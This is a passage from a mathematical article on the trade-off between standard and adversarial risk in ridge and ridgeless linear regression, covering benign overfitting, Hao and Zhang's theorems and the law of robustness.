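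Tuning the penalty on clean data therefore provides most of its benefit, and the remaining trade-off is small. But penalties with the same standard risk can still differ in robustness. Penalties of 0.1 and 10 both give a standard risk of 0.867, while their adversarial risks are 1.33 and 0.94, respectively.

Unlike the conflict on Javanmard and colleagues' frontier, the conflict between the two risks here arises only because there are too few examples to estimate θ well. With unlimited data, a budget of 0.3 and the true value as the target, the true coefficients have standard risk 0 and adversarial risk 0.09, and no linear model improves on either figure.

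### Why a penalty helps even without label noise

A positive penalty lowers robust risk even when the labels are exact. Donhauser and colleagues use "robust risk" to mean adversarial risk with shifts orthogonal to θ, and their formula for the limit of this risk gives the size of the reduction.

Their model has Gaussian features of variance 1 and a true vector of length 1. They fit ridge regression on unaltered training inputs and attack only the test inputs. Writing R for the limiting standard risk and P for the limiting squared length of the part of θ̂ orthogonal to θ, they prove that

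robust risk → R + α²P + 2√(2/π) · α√(PR), with P = R − λ²m².

The term λ²m² is the squared error along the true vector θ, because the fit keeps a fraction 1 − λm of θ. The rest of the standard risk is error orthogonal to θ. The result doesn't depend on whether θ has a few large coefficients or many small ones, since the features have the same distribution in every direction.

Donhauser and colleagues plotted these limits for up to about six features per example, with a budget of 0.4 and a noise variance of 0.2 or 0. Their simulations with 1,000 training examples closely matched the curves. At both noise levels, the best penalty for robust risk gave a lower robust risk than the ridgeless estimator, even with p well above n. With noise and φ = 6, their formula implies that this penalty lowers robust risk by about 0.16, from 1.15 to 1.00, while the best penalty for standard risk lowers standard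 risk by only 0.01. Without noise, the formula gives the following values.

| φ = p/n | Ridgeless standard risk | Ridgeless robust risk | Best λ for robust risk | Standard risk at that λ | Robust risk at that λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.77 | about 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.02 | about 3.5 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 1.07 | about 15 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The reason is easiest to see when the penalty λ is small. Without noise and with φ > 1, the ridgeless fit keeps a fraction 1/φ of the true vector θ. A small λ reduces that fraction slightly, so the squared error along θ rises by about 2λ/φ². Standard risk is flat at λ = 0, so the squared error orthogonal to θ must fall by about the same amount. The adversary can use only the orthogonal error, so robust risk falls while standard risk hardly changes.

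The gain over the ridgeless estimator at high φ is less useful than it looks, because much of it comes from shrinking the predictions almost to 0. At φ = 6 the best ridge model keeps only about 5% of the true vector and has a robust risk of 0.99, compared with 1 for a model that always predicts 0. At φ = 2 the best model keeps 43% of the true vector, compared with 50% for the ridgeless fit, so its predictions are not close to 0, but the penalty lowers the robust risk by only 0.02.

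### How finite-data models approach the frontier

Javanmard and colleagues used adversarial training instead of ridge regression to study the approach to their frontier. Adversarial training minimises the average squared error after an adversary has shifted each training input. They varied the training budget, which is the maximum length of these shifts, and kept the test budget at 0.5. Each training budget gives one model, and the models for a given n/p form a curve of standard against adversarial risk.

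The method is closely related to ridge regression. Donhauser and colleagues expand the training loss for a training budget ε into

mean squared error + ε²‖b‖² + 2ε‖b‖ × mean absolute error.

The first two terms are the ridge objective with λ = ε². The third penalises the norm further unless the model fits every training label exactly. When ε > 0, the loss can reach zero only if all labels are zero, but the model that minimises it can still fit the training data exactly. For example, with one training example, x = 1 and y = 1, the loss is (|1 − b| + ε|b|)², which is smallest at b = 1 for every ε below 1.

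Since this estimator has no closed formula, Javanmard and colleagues reduced its limiting behaviour to an optimisation over five numbers. The predictions closely matched models that they trained by gradient descent on p = 1,000 features. As n/p grew, the curves moved towards the frontier. Javanmard and colleagues also proved that some training budget reaches each point on the frontier in the limit of large n/p. With plentiful data, the training loss approaches adversarial risk at the training budget, whose minimiser is again a shrunken copy of θ. In their illustration, raising the training budget from 0 to 0.5 moves γ from 0 to 0.93 and covers the whole frontier.

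Ridge regression approaches the same frontier, and the limiting formulas show how quickly. The next table uses the setting of their illustration, with ‖θ‖² = σ² = 1, a budget of 0.5 and noisy labels as the target. Standard risk is then lowest at λ = p/n.

| Examples per feature, n/p | Clean optimum λ | Standard risk there | Adversarial risk there | Robust optimum λ | Standard risk there | Adversarial risk there |
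|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 2.29 | about 5 | 0.73 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 2.12 | about 1.25 | 0.35 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.06 | about 0.96 | 0.24 | 1.77 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0 | 2.05 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 1.76 |

At 100 examples per feature, ridge regression is within 0.01 of the lowest adversarial risk on the frontier. At two examples per feature, it does only slightly better than a model that always predicts 0, whose adversarial risk is 2. As the number of examples grows, the best penalty for clean data goes to 0, while the best penalty under attack stays close to 1. Tuning on clean data in this setting therefore gives a model that does worse under attack than always predicting 0, however many examples there are. The conflict is larger here than in the example with φ = 2 because the attack budget and the noise are larger and the target is the noisy label.

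The amount of data also determines whether training for robustness raises or lowers standard risk. With fewer examples than features, Javanmard and colleagues found that small and moderate training budgets lowered standard risk, most steeply when n was close to p. With ten examples per feature, standard risk stayed nearly level at first and then rose as the budget grew. The ridge penalty behaves similarly. In the table, increasing λ up to p/n lowers both risks, and this range narrows as the number of examples per feature grows.

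Without adversarial training, standard risk peaks sharply where the number of features p equals the number of examples n. Small training budgets left the peak near p = n, and larger ones moved it to higher ratios of p to n. Donhauser and colleagues note that adversarial training softens the peak, as a ridge penalty does.

### Why sensitivity stays bounded

With equal variances of 1, the standard risk of a linear model is simply ‖θ̂ − θ‖², the squared distance between its coefficients and the true ones. By the triangle inequality,

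‖θ̂‖ ≤ ‖θ‖ + √(standard risk).

This holds for any estimator, penalty and number of features. In the earlier example with one strong feature, the ridgeless model had a standard risk of 0.0003 and a coefficient norm of about 10, although ‖θ‖ was 1. With equal variances, a model with that standard risk has a norm of at most 1.02.

At the clean optimum an even stronger statement is true in the proportional limit. Substituting λ = φσ²/‖θ‖² into the two limiting formulas gives

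standard risk = ‖θ‖²λm and squared norm = ‖θ‖²(1 − λm).

The two add up to ‖θ‖², as 0.707 and 0.293 do in the example with φ = 2. A ridge model tuned on clean data is therefore always less sensitive to input shifts than the true function. It can still have a higher adversarial risk than the true function, because adversarial risk also includes the model's errors on clean data.

Only an inaccurate model can have a large norm, and in the proportional limit the ridgeless estimator becomes arbitrarily inaccurate only near p = n. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* gives its limits:

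| | Standard risk | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|
| φ < 1 | σ²φ/(1 − φ) | ‖θ‖² + σ²φ/(1 − φ) |
| φ > 1 | ‖θ‖²(1 − 1/φ) + σ²/(φ − 1) | ‖θ‖²/φ + σ²/(φ − 1) |

The noise terms in the two columns are identical, so noise adds the same amount to the squared norm of the coefficient vector as to standard risk. With ‖θ‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.5, the squared norm is 1 at φ = 2 but about 51 at φ = 1.01. Standard risk is then about 50, so a test on clean data would reveal the problem.

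The case p = n is special because of the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n. In the limit, the positive eigenvalues lie between (1 − √φ)² and (1 + √φ)², which is 0.17 to 5.8 at φ = 2. The ridgeless fit divides by these eigenvalues, so the amount it can amplify noise is bounded as long as the lower end stays away from zero. At φ = 1 the lower end reaches zero and the amplification is unbounded. A modest penalty makes it bounded again. With φ = 1 and the same signal and noise, λ = 0.1 gives a standard risk of 0.73 and a squared norm of 1.19.

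These limits describe typical training sets, but an unlucky one can produce an eigenvalue close to zero even when p and n differ. *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) calculates how often this happens. For the ridgeless estimator, the probability that standard risk exceeds its limit by any fixed amount falls roughly like exp(−½|1 − φ| n log n). A single eigenvalue of about 1/n is enough to cause the excess. For any fixed λ > 0, the probability falls much faster, with an exponent of order n². Because the noise terms are identical, these unlucky training sets also lengthen the coefficient vector.

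On every training set, a positive penalty keeps the noise part of the squared norm at or below σ²/(4λ), because the ratio s/(s + λ)² is never larger than 1/(4λ). At λ = 1 in the φ = 2 example this bound is 0.125, close to the typical value of 0.104. This protection against bad draws hardly matters for most sample sizes. With n = 100 and p = 200, for example, the leading term of Zhu and Lu's rate is already about e⁻²³⁰. It does matter when p is close to n, because if p and n are fixed and differ by 1, the probability that the ridgeless risk exceeds a high level x falls only about as fast as 1/x.

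Hao and Zhang describe the adversarial effect as mild in the settings of both Javanmard and colleagues and Donhauser and colleagues, and the bound on the norm supports this description. They also object that the true function in Javanmard and colleagues' paper is not robust. The function's squared norm grows in proportion to p, but so does the noise variance, and Javanmard and colleagues divide both risks by p. Rescaling the labels gives the fixed signal and noise used here, so the growth doesn't affect comparisons between penalties.

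For other covariances the same argument gives

‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ standard risk / smallest feature variance,

where the smallest variance is the lowest eigenvalue of Σ. If standard risk goes to 0 and the true coefficients stay bounded, the coefficient norm can diverge only if that smallest variance also goes to 0.

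## Why can a model that fits noise predict well and still be easy to attack?

A model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well if the data have very many low-variance directions. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens for the ridgeless estimator. Most research on the subject uses this estimator because gradient descent started at zero converges to it, as *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) explains. Hao and Zhang showed that the same data make the estimator extremely sensitive to an adversary unless the label noise is very small.

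### Effective ranks and the critical index

Bartlett and colleagues measure the number of low-variance directions with two effective ranks. Both leave out the first k principal directions and use the variances of the rest:

r_k = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + ...) / λₖ₊₁,

R_k = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + ...)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + ...).

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal the number of directions. Otherwise both are smaller, and r_k ≤ R_k ≤ r_k². For example, if there are 101 directions, one with variance 1 and a hundred with variance 0.01 each, then r₀ = 2 and R₀ is about 4.

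The critical index k* is the first k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant. The comparison with n comes from the n × n matrix of inner products between the training inputs after the first k directions are removed. Each diagonal entry is close to the total variance of the remaining directions. A single direction of variance λₖ₊₁ adds an eigenvalue of about nλₖ₊₁, because the squares of its n training values sum to about that much. If the total variance is well above nλₖ₊₁, no single direction stands out, and Bartlett and colleagues prove that all n eigenvalues are then within a constant factor of the total. The directions beyond k* are called the tail. If T is their total variance, their matrix of inner products behaves like T times the identity.

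In the earlier example, n = 10,000, and there was one strong feature of variance 1 and 10⁸ weak features with a total variance of 100. Because r₀ = 101 is far below n and r₁ = 10⁸ is far above it, the critical index is 1, and the weak features form the tail.

### The four parts of the condition

The tail acts as a ridge penalty of size τ = T/n. Tsigler and Bartlett (2023), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, used this to bound the signal part of standard risk as well as the noise part. For the ridgeless estimator, standard risk is at most a constant times

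Σ_{i>k*} λᵢθᵢ² + τ² Σ_{i≤k*} θᵢ²/λᵢ + σ²k*/n + σ²n/R_{k*}.

Hao and Zhang's benign overfitting condition requires the first two terms, and the ratios k*/n and n/R_{k*}, to go to 0 as n grows.

The first term is the tail's contribution to the variance of the true values. As Tsigler and Bartlett explain, the model learns almost none of this signal, so it predicts well only if the true function depends very little on the tail.

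The second term is the error caused by the tail's extra penalty. This penalty shrinks the coefficient of a leading direction with variance λᵢ by a fraction of about τ/λᵢ, which adds λᵢ(τ/λᵢ)²θᵢ² to standard risk. The added risk vanishes only if the tail's total variance is small compared with n times the variances of the directions that carry the signal.

The ratio k*/n is the usual error from estimating k* coefficients from n noisy examples, so it is small only if there are few leading directions compared with examples. The last ratio, n/R_{k*}, is small only if the tail has many more directions than there are examples, with unequal directions counted by their effective rank. In the example, the first term is 0, and the other three each contribute about 0.0001 to the ridgeless standard risk.

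The two noise terms are unavoidable. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the expected standard risk is at least a constant times their sum, and that this risk stays above a constant times σ² if k* is proportional to n.

The eigenvalues must therefore decrease slowly enough to leave a long tail, but their sum must stay small compared with n. Few fixed spectra meet both conditions. If λₖ = 1/k², then r_k is about k, which reaches bn only when k is about bn, so k*/n does not approach zero. Among spectra of the form 1/(k^a · log^c(k + 1)), Bartlett and colleagues find that overfitting is benign only for a = 1 and c > 1.

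Benign overfitting is much more common if the spectrum can change with n. Bartlett and colleagues start with variances that decrease exponentially and add the same small variance to each of p directions. Overfitting is then benign exactly when p is of larger order than n and the total added variance is of smaller order than n, but not exponentially small in n. If the addition were exponentially small, the original variances would still dominate in a number of directions proportional to n, and k* would be too large.

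Tsigler and Bartlett illustrate the role of unequal variances with 60 noisy samples of the curve cos(3x). When they use 2,000 cosine features of equal weight, the ridgeless fit passes through every sample and predicts roughly zero elsewhere. When they divide each feature by its frequency, the fit recovers the curve from the low-frequency features and matches the noise with the high-frequency ones.

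### Where the noise goes

A short calculation shows how the tail can hide noise from clean inputs but not from an adversary. Let uᵢ be the tail part of training input i, and let εᵢ be the noise in its label. The leading directions fit only a small share of the noise. For the rest, (XXᵀ)⁻¹ is close to division by T, so the noise adds approximately the vector

w = (ε₁u₁ + ε₂u₂ + ... + εₙuₙ) / T

to the fitted coefficients. Each training input contributes its own tail part, in proportion to the noise in its label.

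At training input i, the vector w changes the prediction by uᵢᵀw. This change is about εᵢ, because ‖uᵢ‖² is close to T and the tail parts of different inputs are nearly orthogonal. The model therefore reproduces the noise in every training label.

A fresh input has a tail part u that is nearly orthogonal to all the uᵢ. Each inner product uᵀuᵢ has mean zero and variance Σ_{j>k*} λⱼ² = T²/R_{k*}. Adding n of them with weights εᵢ/T gives

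variance of uᵀw ≈ n · (σ²/T²) · (T²/R_{k*}) = nσ²/R_{k*},

which is the last term of the bound on standard risk. If the tail has many more effective directions than there are examples, the noise hardly affects predictions on clean inputs.

The near-orthogonality also determines the length of w. The cross terms mostly cancel, leaving

‖w‖² ≈ n · (σ²/T²) · T = nσ²/T.

A fresh input lines up with w only by chance, but an adversary can shift the input along w directly, so the effect of the attack does not depend on the number of tail directions. Hao and Zhang describe this as destroying the near-orthogonality between the input and w that kept standard risk low.

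In the example, σ² = 1 and the vector w has length 10. A fresh input's coordinate along w has a standard deviation of only 0.001, so the noise typically changes a clean prediction by 0.01. The attack of length 0.1 can move the input by 100 standard deviations along w, which changes the prediction by 1. The training inputs lie about that far along w, since their coordinates in that direction are about εᵢ/10, or typically about 0.1 in size.

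### Hao and Zhang's Theorem 1

Hao and Zhang assume that the features are linear combinations of independent components whose extreme values are no more common than a Gaussian's, up to constants. They also assume the four-part condition and a noise variance σ² of larger order than T/n. Theorem 1 states that for the ridgeless estimator and any attack budget α > 0,

standard risk → 0 and adversarial risk / α² → ∞

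in probability as n grows. For the true function, the second ratio stays finite.

The first limit comes from the bound on standard risk. For the second, it is enough to show that the average squared coefficient norm diverges. At λ = 0, the noise part of this norm simplifies to

σ² tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹) = σ²(1/μ₁ + 1/μ₂ + ... + 1/μₙ),

where μ₁, ..., μₙ are the eigenvalues of XXᵀ. It is therefore large if many of these eigenvalues are small.

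The matrix XXᵀ is the sum of a part from the k* leading directions and a part from the tail. With high probability, no eigenvalue of the tail part exceeds cT, where c is a constant. The leading part has rank at most k*, so adding it can push at most k* eigenvalues above that level. At least n − k* of the μ's are therefore no larger than cT, and

average squared norm ≥ σ²(n − k*)/(cT).

Since k*/n goes to 0, this is nσ²/T up to a constant factor, which agrees with the length of w. It diverges because σ² is of larger order than T/n. Hao and Zhang obtain the same bound by summing the contributions of each principal direction. Their version also covers positive penalties up to τ.

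A slightly weaker bound requires no assumptions about the spectrum. The average of 1/μ is at least 1 divided by the average of μ, and the eigenvalues of XXᵀ add up to the total squared length of the training inputs. If L² is their mean squared length, then

average squared norm ≥ nσ²/L²

on every training set that the model can fit exactly for any labels. In the example L² is about 101, so the bound is 99, and the noise part of the squared norm is 100.

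An attack of length L/√n can therefore change the prediction by at least σ, in root mean square over the label noise. For n = 10,000, this attack is 1% of the typical input length. But the ridgeless model isn't necessarily more sensitive than the true function. If all p features have equal variance and the true values have variance v, then ‖θ‖² = vp/L². With p larger than n and v at least σ², the true function's sensitivity exceeds the lower bound on the model's sensitivity. In the benign setting, by contrast, a few high-variance directions carry the signal, so the true coefficient vector can be short.

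### How much noise is needed

The noise part of the squared norm is about nσ²/T = σ²/τ, and the noise threshold in Theorem 1 is the requirement that this ratio diverges. The threshold is very low when overfitting is benign, because the second part of the condition for benign overfitting requires τ² Σ_{i≤k*} θᵢ²/λᵢ to vanish. This sum is at least τ²/λ₁ times the squared length of the leading true coefficients. If that length does not vanish and the largest variance λ₁ stays bounded, τ must go to 0, and any fixed noise level then exceeds the threshold by a growing factor.

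The table varies the label noise in the example, where τ = 0.01. It uses no penalty and an attack budget of 0.1.

| Noise variance σ² | Standard risk | Squared norm | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00030 | 101 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.00012 | 11 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.00010 | 2.0 | 0.022 |
| 0 | 0.00010 | 0.99 | 0.012 |

Even when the noise has a tenth of the variance of the true values, adversarial risk is about ten times as high as without noise. At σ² = τ, the noise adds only about as much to the squared norm as the signal does. From the first row to the last, adversarial risk falls by a factor of about 90, but standard risk falls by a factor of only 3. A test on clean data would show that all four models predict very well but would reveal little about how differently they respond to attacks.

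Adversarial risk can diverge even if the noise shrinks as n grows, as long as the noise shrinks more slowly than τ. In one of Hao and Zhang's examples, the variances are λᵢ = i^−(1 + 1/√n) and the noise variance is n^(−1/4). The tail's total variance is then about √n, so τ is about n^(−1/2) and the lower bound on the squared norm grows like n^(1/4). Adversarial risk therefore diverges slowly. Up to constants, the bound is 10 for ten thousand examples and 100 for a hundred million.

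Hao and Zhang write that their lower bound grows "superlinearly" in nσ². This would require T to go to 0, and the claim is false in their own example, where nσ² grows like n^(3/4) and the bound only like n^(1/4). The mistake does not affect Theorem 1, which requires only that the bound diverge, however slowly.

### Why exact labels are safe

If the labels contain no noise, the ridgeless estimate is Mθ, where M projects onto the span of the training inputs. A projection cannot lengthen a vector, so

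‖θ̂‖ ≤ ‖θ‖

on every training set, for any spectrum and any number of features. The upper bound on adversarial risk then gives

adversarial risk ≤ 2(α²‖θ‖² + standard risk).

If standard risk goes to zero, adversarial risk is eventually at most about twice that of the true function. Hao and Zhang conclude that the vulnerability comes from fitting noise. Fitting the training data exactly does not cause this vulnerability when the labels are correct.

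This guarantee is relative to the true function, so if the true function is very sensitive, the fit can be too. A positive penalty may still lower adversarial risk, as it does in the noiseless equal-variance case, but the risk does not diverge without one.

### The law of robustness

Hao and Zhang's result seems to conflict with a well-known theorem about the benefits of large models. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure a model's sensitivity by its Lipschitz constant, the largest change in its prediction per unit of input shift. For a linear model this is the coefficient norm. They consider models with N parameters and inputs with d dimensions. With high probability, any such model whose training error is below the noise level by a fixed margin has

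Lipschitz constant ≥ a constant × √(nd/N),

up to logarithmic factors. Fitting n labels generally takes about n parameters, but fitting them with a bounded Lipschitz constant takes about nd.

The theorem assumes that the labels are noisy and bounded and that the parameters are not extremely large. It also assumes isoperimetry, a property of the inputs which implies that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on most inputs. Gaussian inputs with equal variances and points spread evenly over a sphere both have this property when scaled to a typical length of 1.

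The proof starts with a single function chosen before the data are drawn. If its Lipschitz constant is ℓ, isoperimetry makes it nearly constant, so the probability that it matches n random labels of +1 and −1 is at most about exp(−nd/ℓ²). Up to logarithmic factors, a class with N parameters behaves like a collection of e^N functions. One of them is likely to fit the labels only if N is at least about nd/ℓ². Solving for ℓ gives the law, which says that ℓ must be at least about √(nd/N).

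Bubeck and Sellke also show that about nd parameters can be enough. On a high-dimensional sphere the training inputs are far apart, so a function made of one smooth bump per input can match every label and have a bounded Lipschitz constant. This function needs n(d + 1) parameters to record each input and its label. The construction proves that a smooth exact fit exists, but not that any training method finds one. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) makes the same distinction when it says the law predicts the "potential" existence of such a function. It adds that on more general data, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough.

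A linear model has one parameter per input dimension, so N = d and the law's bound is √n regardless of the number of features. The bound nσ²/L² on the squared norm gives the same √n growth in the norm when L = 1 and the noise level is fixed. In benign overfitting, the model has many more parameters than examples, but it would need about n times as many parameters to reach the nd that the law requires for a smooth fit.

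The law is much weaker for data with strongly unequal variances. In the example, a function can vary along the strong feature without a large Lipschitz constant, which weakens isoperimetry. If we ignore the requirement of bounded labels, the law's lower bound is then only of order √(n/p) = 0.01, far below the ridgeless coefficient norm of about 10.

### What Hao and Zhang refute

Hao and Zhang say that Bubeck and Sellke's work would suggest that overparameterisation with benign overfitting also helps robustness, and that their own theorem disproves this conjecture. The conjecture does not follow from Bubeck and Sellke's law. The law makes many parameters necessary for a smooth fit to noisy labels, but does not guarantee that a model with many parameters will fit them smoothly. A large model that fits them with a high Lipschitz constant is therefore consistent with the law.

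Their theorem does show that more parameters are not sufficient, at least for the ridgeless estimator. If the number of weak features in the example rises from 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ while their total variance stays at 100, standard risk falls from 0.0003 to 0.0002 because the noise is spread over more directions, but the coefficient norm stays at about 10. Increasing the weak features' total variance would reduce the norm but also shrink the strong coefficient, as a larger penalty does.

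Bubeck and Sellke's discussion of neural networks, which can gain parameters without gaining input dimensions, gives the stronger reading some support. They cite experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, in which accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% once networks had around 200,000 parameters. With rough guesses for the effective dimension of the images, the law gives an estimate of one to ten million parameters. They also raise the possibility that robust models for the much larger ImageNet dataset did not yet exist because networks were too small. But they call this comparison highly speculative, and they leave the relation between fitting noise, worst-case sensitivity and accuracy under attack as an open problem. Later extensions to other data distributions and loss functions are also lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant, according to the summary in *Does Order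 Matter* (2026).

Bubeck and Sellke note that one can avoid the law without a larger model by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level. A ridge penalty has a similar effect. In the example with σ² = 1, the average squared training error is 0 without a penalty, about 0.25 at λ = 0.01 and about 0.8 at λ = 0.09. The coefficient norm falls as this error rises.

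## Can a ridge estimator still be accurate and robust in the limit?

A ridge estimator can be both accurate and robust in the limit. In both examples that Hao and Zhang use to illustrate their trade-off, a penalty that shrinks slowly as n grows sends standard risk to 0 and keeps adversarial risk bounded. Yet in their abstract, they describe the result as implying that the two risks "cannot both be small at the same time" for any single choice of the penalty.

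Their Theorem 2 states the trade-off for problems with benign overfitting, enough label noise, and variances and signal that both decrease slowly from one principal direction to the next. In such problems, if adversarial risk stays bounded as n grows, the ratio of standard risk to ridgeless standard risk must diverge. But the ridgeless standard risk goes to 0 when overfitting is benign, so the ratio can diverge even if the standard risk also goes to 0.

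The trade-off is in convergence rate. An absolute trade-off would keep standard risk above some fixed positive level whenever adversarial risk is bounded. Theorem 2 does not establish that, and the examples contradict it. Hao and Zhang describe the trade-off accurately at the end of their proof, where they write that a stable adversarial risk brings a "corresponding loss in convergence rate".

### The first example

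The first example is the one in which the label noise shrinks as n grows but the ridgeless estimator's adversarial risk still diverges. With its true coefficients, the full setting is

λᵢ = i^−(1 + 1/√n), θᵢ² = 1/(i log²(i + 1)), σ² = n^(−1/4).

For the directions that matter, λᵢ is close to 1/i. The squared coefficients add up to about 3.4 for every n, and the critical index k* is of order √n. The total variance is about √n, so τ is about n^(−1/2).

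The fit misses a fraction of about κ/λᵢ of the coefficient in directions whose variance is well above the effective penalty κ, and nearly all of it where the variance is well below κ. The boundary lies near i = 1/κ, and the directions beyond it contribute

Σ_{i>1/κ} λᵢθᵢ² ≈ Σ_{i>1/κ} 1/(i² log² i) ≈ κ/log²(1/κ).

The directions before the boundary contribute κ² Σ_{i≤1/κ} θᵢ²/λᵢ, which is of the same order. Without a penalty, κ is about n^(−1/2), so the signal error is of order n^(−1/2)/log² n. Noise adds about n^(−3/4), which is smaller for large n. But the average squared norm grows at least like n^(1/4).

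Now let λ = n^(−3/8). This penalty is n^(1/8) times as large as τ, so for large n it makes up nearly all of κ. In the noise part of the squared norm, each term s/(s + λ)² is at most s/λ². The eigenvalues s of XᵀX/n add up to the average squared length of the training inputs, which is close to √n. The noise part is therefore at most about

σ²√n/(nλ²) = n^(−1/4) · n^(1/2) / (n · n^(−3/4)) = 1.

The signal part cannot exceed ‖θ‖², so the average squared norm is at most about 4.4. Standard risk is now of order n^(−3/8)/log² n, which still goes to 0, but about n^(1/8) times more slowly than without a penalty.

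The table gives the orders for four choices of λ, leaving out constant factors.

| Penalty λ | Noise part of squared norm | Standard risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n^(1/4) | n^(−1/2)/log² n |
| n^(−3/8) | 1 | n^(−3/8)/log² n |
| n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/12) | n^(−1/3)/log² n |
| fixed | n^(−3/4) | does not vanish |

With λ = n^(−1/3), the noise part of the norm disappears as n grows, and adversarial risk approaches α²‖θ‖², the risk of the true coefficients. With λ = n^(−3/8), the risk also converges, but to a somewhat higher limit.

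For penalties between τ and the largest variance, Hao and Zhang prove a lower bound on the norm that matches the upper bound above, up to constants. In this example, the norm therefore diverges for any penalty of smaller order than n^(−3/8), and the slowdown of about n^(1/8) is the smallest that keeps the estimator robust.

### The paper's own upper bound

Theorem 5 in Hao and Zhang's paper bounds standard risk from above for every λ ≥ 0, and it already shows that standard risk converges at λ = n^(−3/8). The bound has the same form as the ridgeless bound, except that the penalty now enters the second term:

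(τ² + λ²) Σ_{i≤k*} θᵢ²/λᵢ.

The sum is of order √n/log² n and λ² = n^(−3/4), so this term is of order n^(−1/4)/log² n. The term for the signal in the tail doesn't depend on λ, and the noise terms are no larger than without a penalty, so the whole bound goes to 0.

The bound is looser than the order in the table because it keeps the boundary at k* even when λ is well above τ. For directions between n^(3/8) and √n, it counts an error of λ²θᵢ²/λᵢ, although a direction of variance λᵢ can contribute at most about λᵢθᵢ². Tsigler and Bartlett allow any boundary k in their version of the bound. With k = n^(3/8), the quantity

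(λ + tail variance beyond k, divided by n) / λₖ₊₁

stays close to a constant, which is the condition under which they prove that their upper and lower bounds agree up to constant factors. Both bounds then give n^(−3/8)/log² n.

### What the slower rate costs at n = 10,000

At n = 10,000 the factor n^(1/8) is only about 3.2. The actual increase in standard risk also depends on the constants, which the formulas from the earlier example with one strong feature can estimate once they cover a whole spectrum:

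standard risk ≈ Σᵢ λᵢθᵢ²(κ/(λᵢ + κ))² + (σ²/n) Σᵢ (λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ))²,

squared norm ≈ Σᵢ θᵢ²(λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ))² + (σ²/n) Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)².

Here σ² = 0.1 and the penalty n^(−3/8) is about 0.032. The tail adds a little under 0.01, so κ is about 0.0096 without the penalty and 0.041 with it. The last column of the table assumes Gaussian inputs and a budget of α = 0.1, about 1% of the typical input length.

| Coefficients | Standard risk | Squared norm | Adversarial risk |
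|---|---|---|---|
| Ridgeless | 0.0019 | 13.4 | 0.16 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.032 | 0.0095 | 3.2 | 0.070 |
| Truth | 0 | 3.4 | 0.034 |

The penalty makes standard risk five times as large and cuts adversarial risk by more than half. Both standard risks are tiny compared with the variance of the true values, which is about 2.4. On fresh noisy labels, the mean squared error would rise from about 0.102 to about 0.110, so a user who cares only about clean predictions would see about 7% more error.

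The increase in standard risk looks larger when measured in extra examples. Going by the powers of n alone, the penalised estimator needs about n^(4/3) examples to match the standard risk of the ridgeless one at n. For n = 10,000, that is about 215,000. These are two different problems in the sequence, however, because the spectrum and the noise level also change with n.

The size of the slowdown depends on how the signal is spread over the spectrum. As in the example with one strong feature, removing the excess norm requires raising the effective penalty κ from τ to about √(σ²τ), an increase by a factor of √(σ²/τ). The signal error in that example grows like κ², so making the estimator robust multiplies the error by the square of this factor. Here the error grows roughly in proportion to κ, so it increases only by about the factor itself.

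### The second example

Hao and Zhang's second example has variances λᵢ = 1/i for i up to e^(n^(3/4)), squared coefficients θᵢ² = 1/(i log³ i) and noise variance σ² = 1/log n. The first coefficient is undefined because log 1 = 0, but replacing log i with log(i + 1) fixes this. Hao and Zhang give the effective rank R_{k*} as n^(3/2), but their spectrum gives n^(7/4). Correcting the rank makes one noise term smaller and does not affect the orders below.

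The total variance is about n^(3/4), so τ is about n^(−1/4). The same calculation as before gives a ridgeless standard risk of order n^(−1/4)/log³ n and a squared norm of order at least n^(1/4)/log n.

With λ = n^(−1/8), the noise part of the squared norm is at most of order

(1/log n) · n^(3/4)/(n · n^(−1/4)) = 1/log n,

which goes to 0. Standard risk is of order n^(−1/8)/log³ n. It also goes to 0, but n^(1/8) times more slowly than the ridgeless risk. Theorem 5 again ensures convergence, although only just: its second term is of order 1/log³ n.

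### A general argument

The conclusion from the two examples holds for a wide class of problems. The following derivation proves this using standard facts about ridge regression and covariance matrices. Hao and Zhang do not claim this result.

Write tr(Σ) for the total variance of the features. Suppose that the largest variance λ₁, the signal norm ‖θ‖ and the noise variance σ² stay bounded as n grows, and that tr(Σ)/n goes to 0. Let λ go to 0 so slowly that

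σ² tr(Σ)/(nλ²) → 0.

Such a penalty always exists. For example, λ = (tr(Σ)/n)^(1/3) turns the left side into σ²(tr(Σ)/n)^(1/3), which goes to 0.

**Noise.** As in the first example, the noise part of the squared norm is at most σ²/(nλ²) times the average squared length of the training inputs. This average has expected value tr(Σ), so the noise part goes to 0 in probability. The noise part of standard risk multiplies each term by the variance of new inputs in that direction, which is at most λ₁, so this part goes to 0 as well.

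**Signal.** Let Σ̂ = XᵀX/n be the sample covariance. The part of θ that the fit misses is

(I − M)θ = λ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹θ,

and the signal error is the variance of new inputs along this vector, θᵀ(I − M)Σ(I − M)θ. Replacing Σ with Σ̂ + (Σ − Σ̂) splits it into two pieces.

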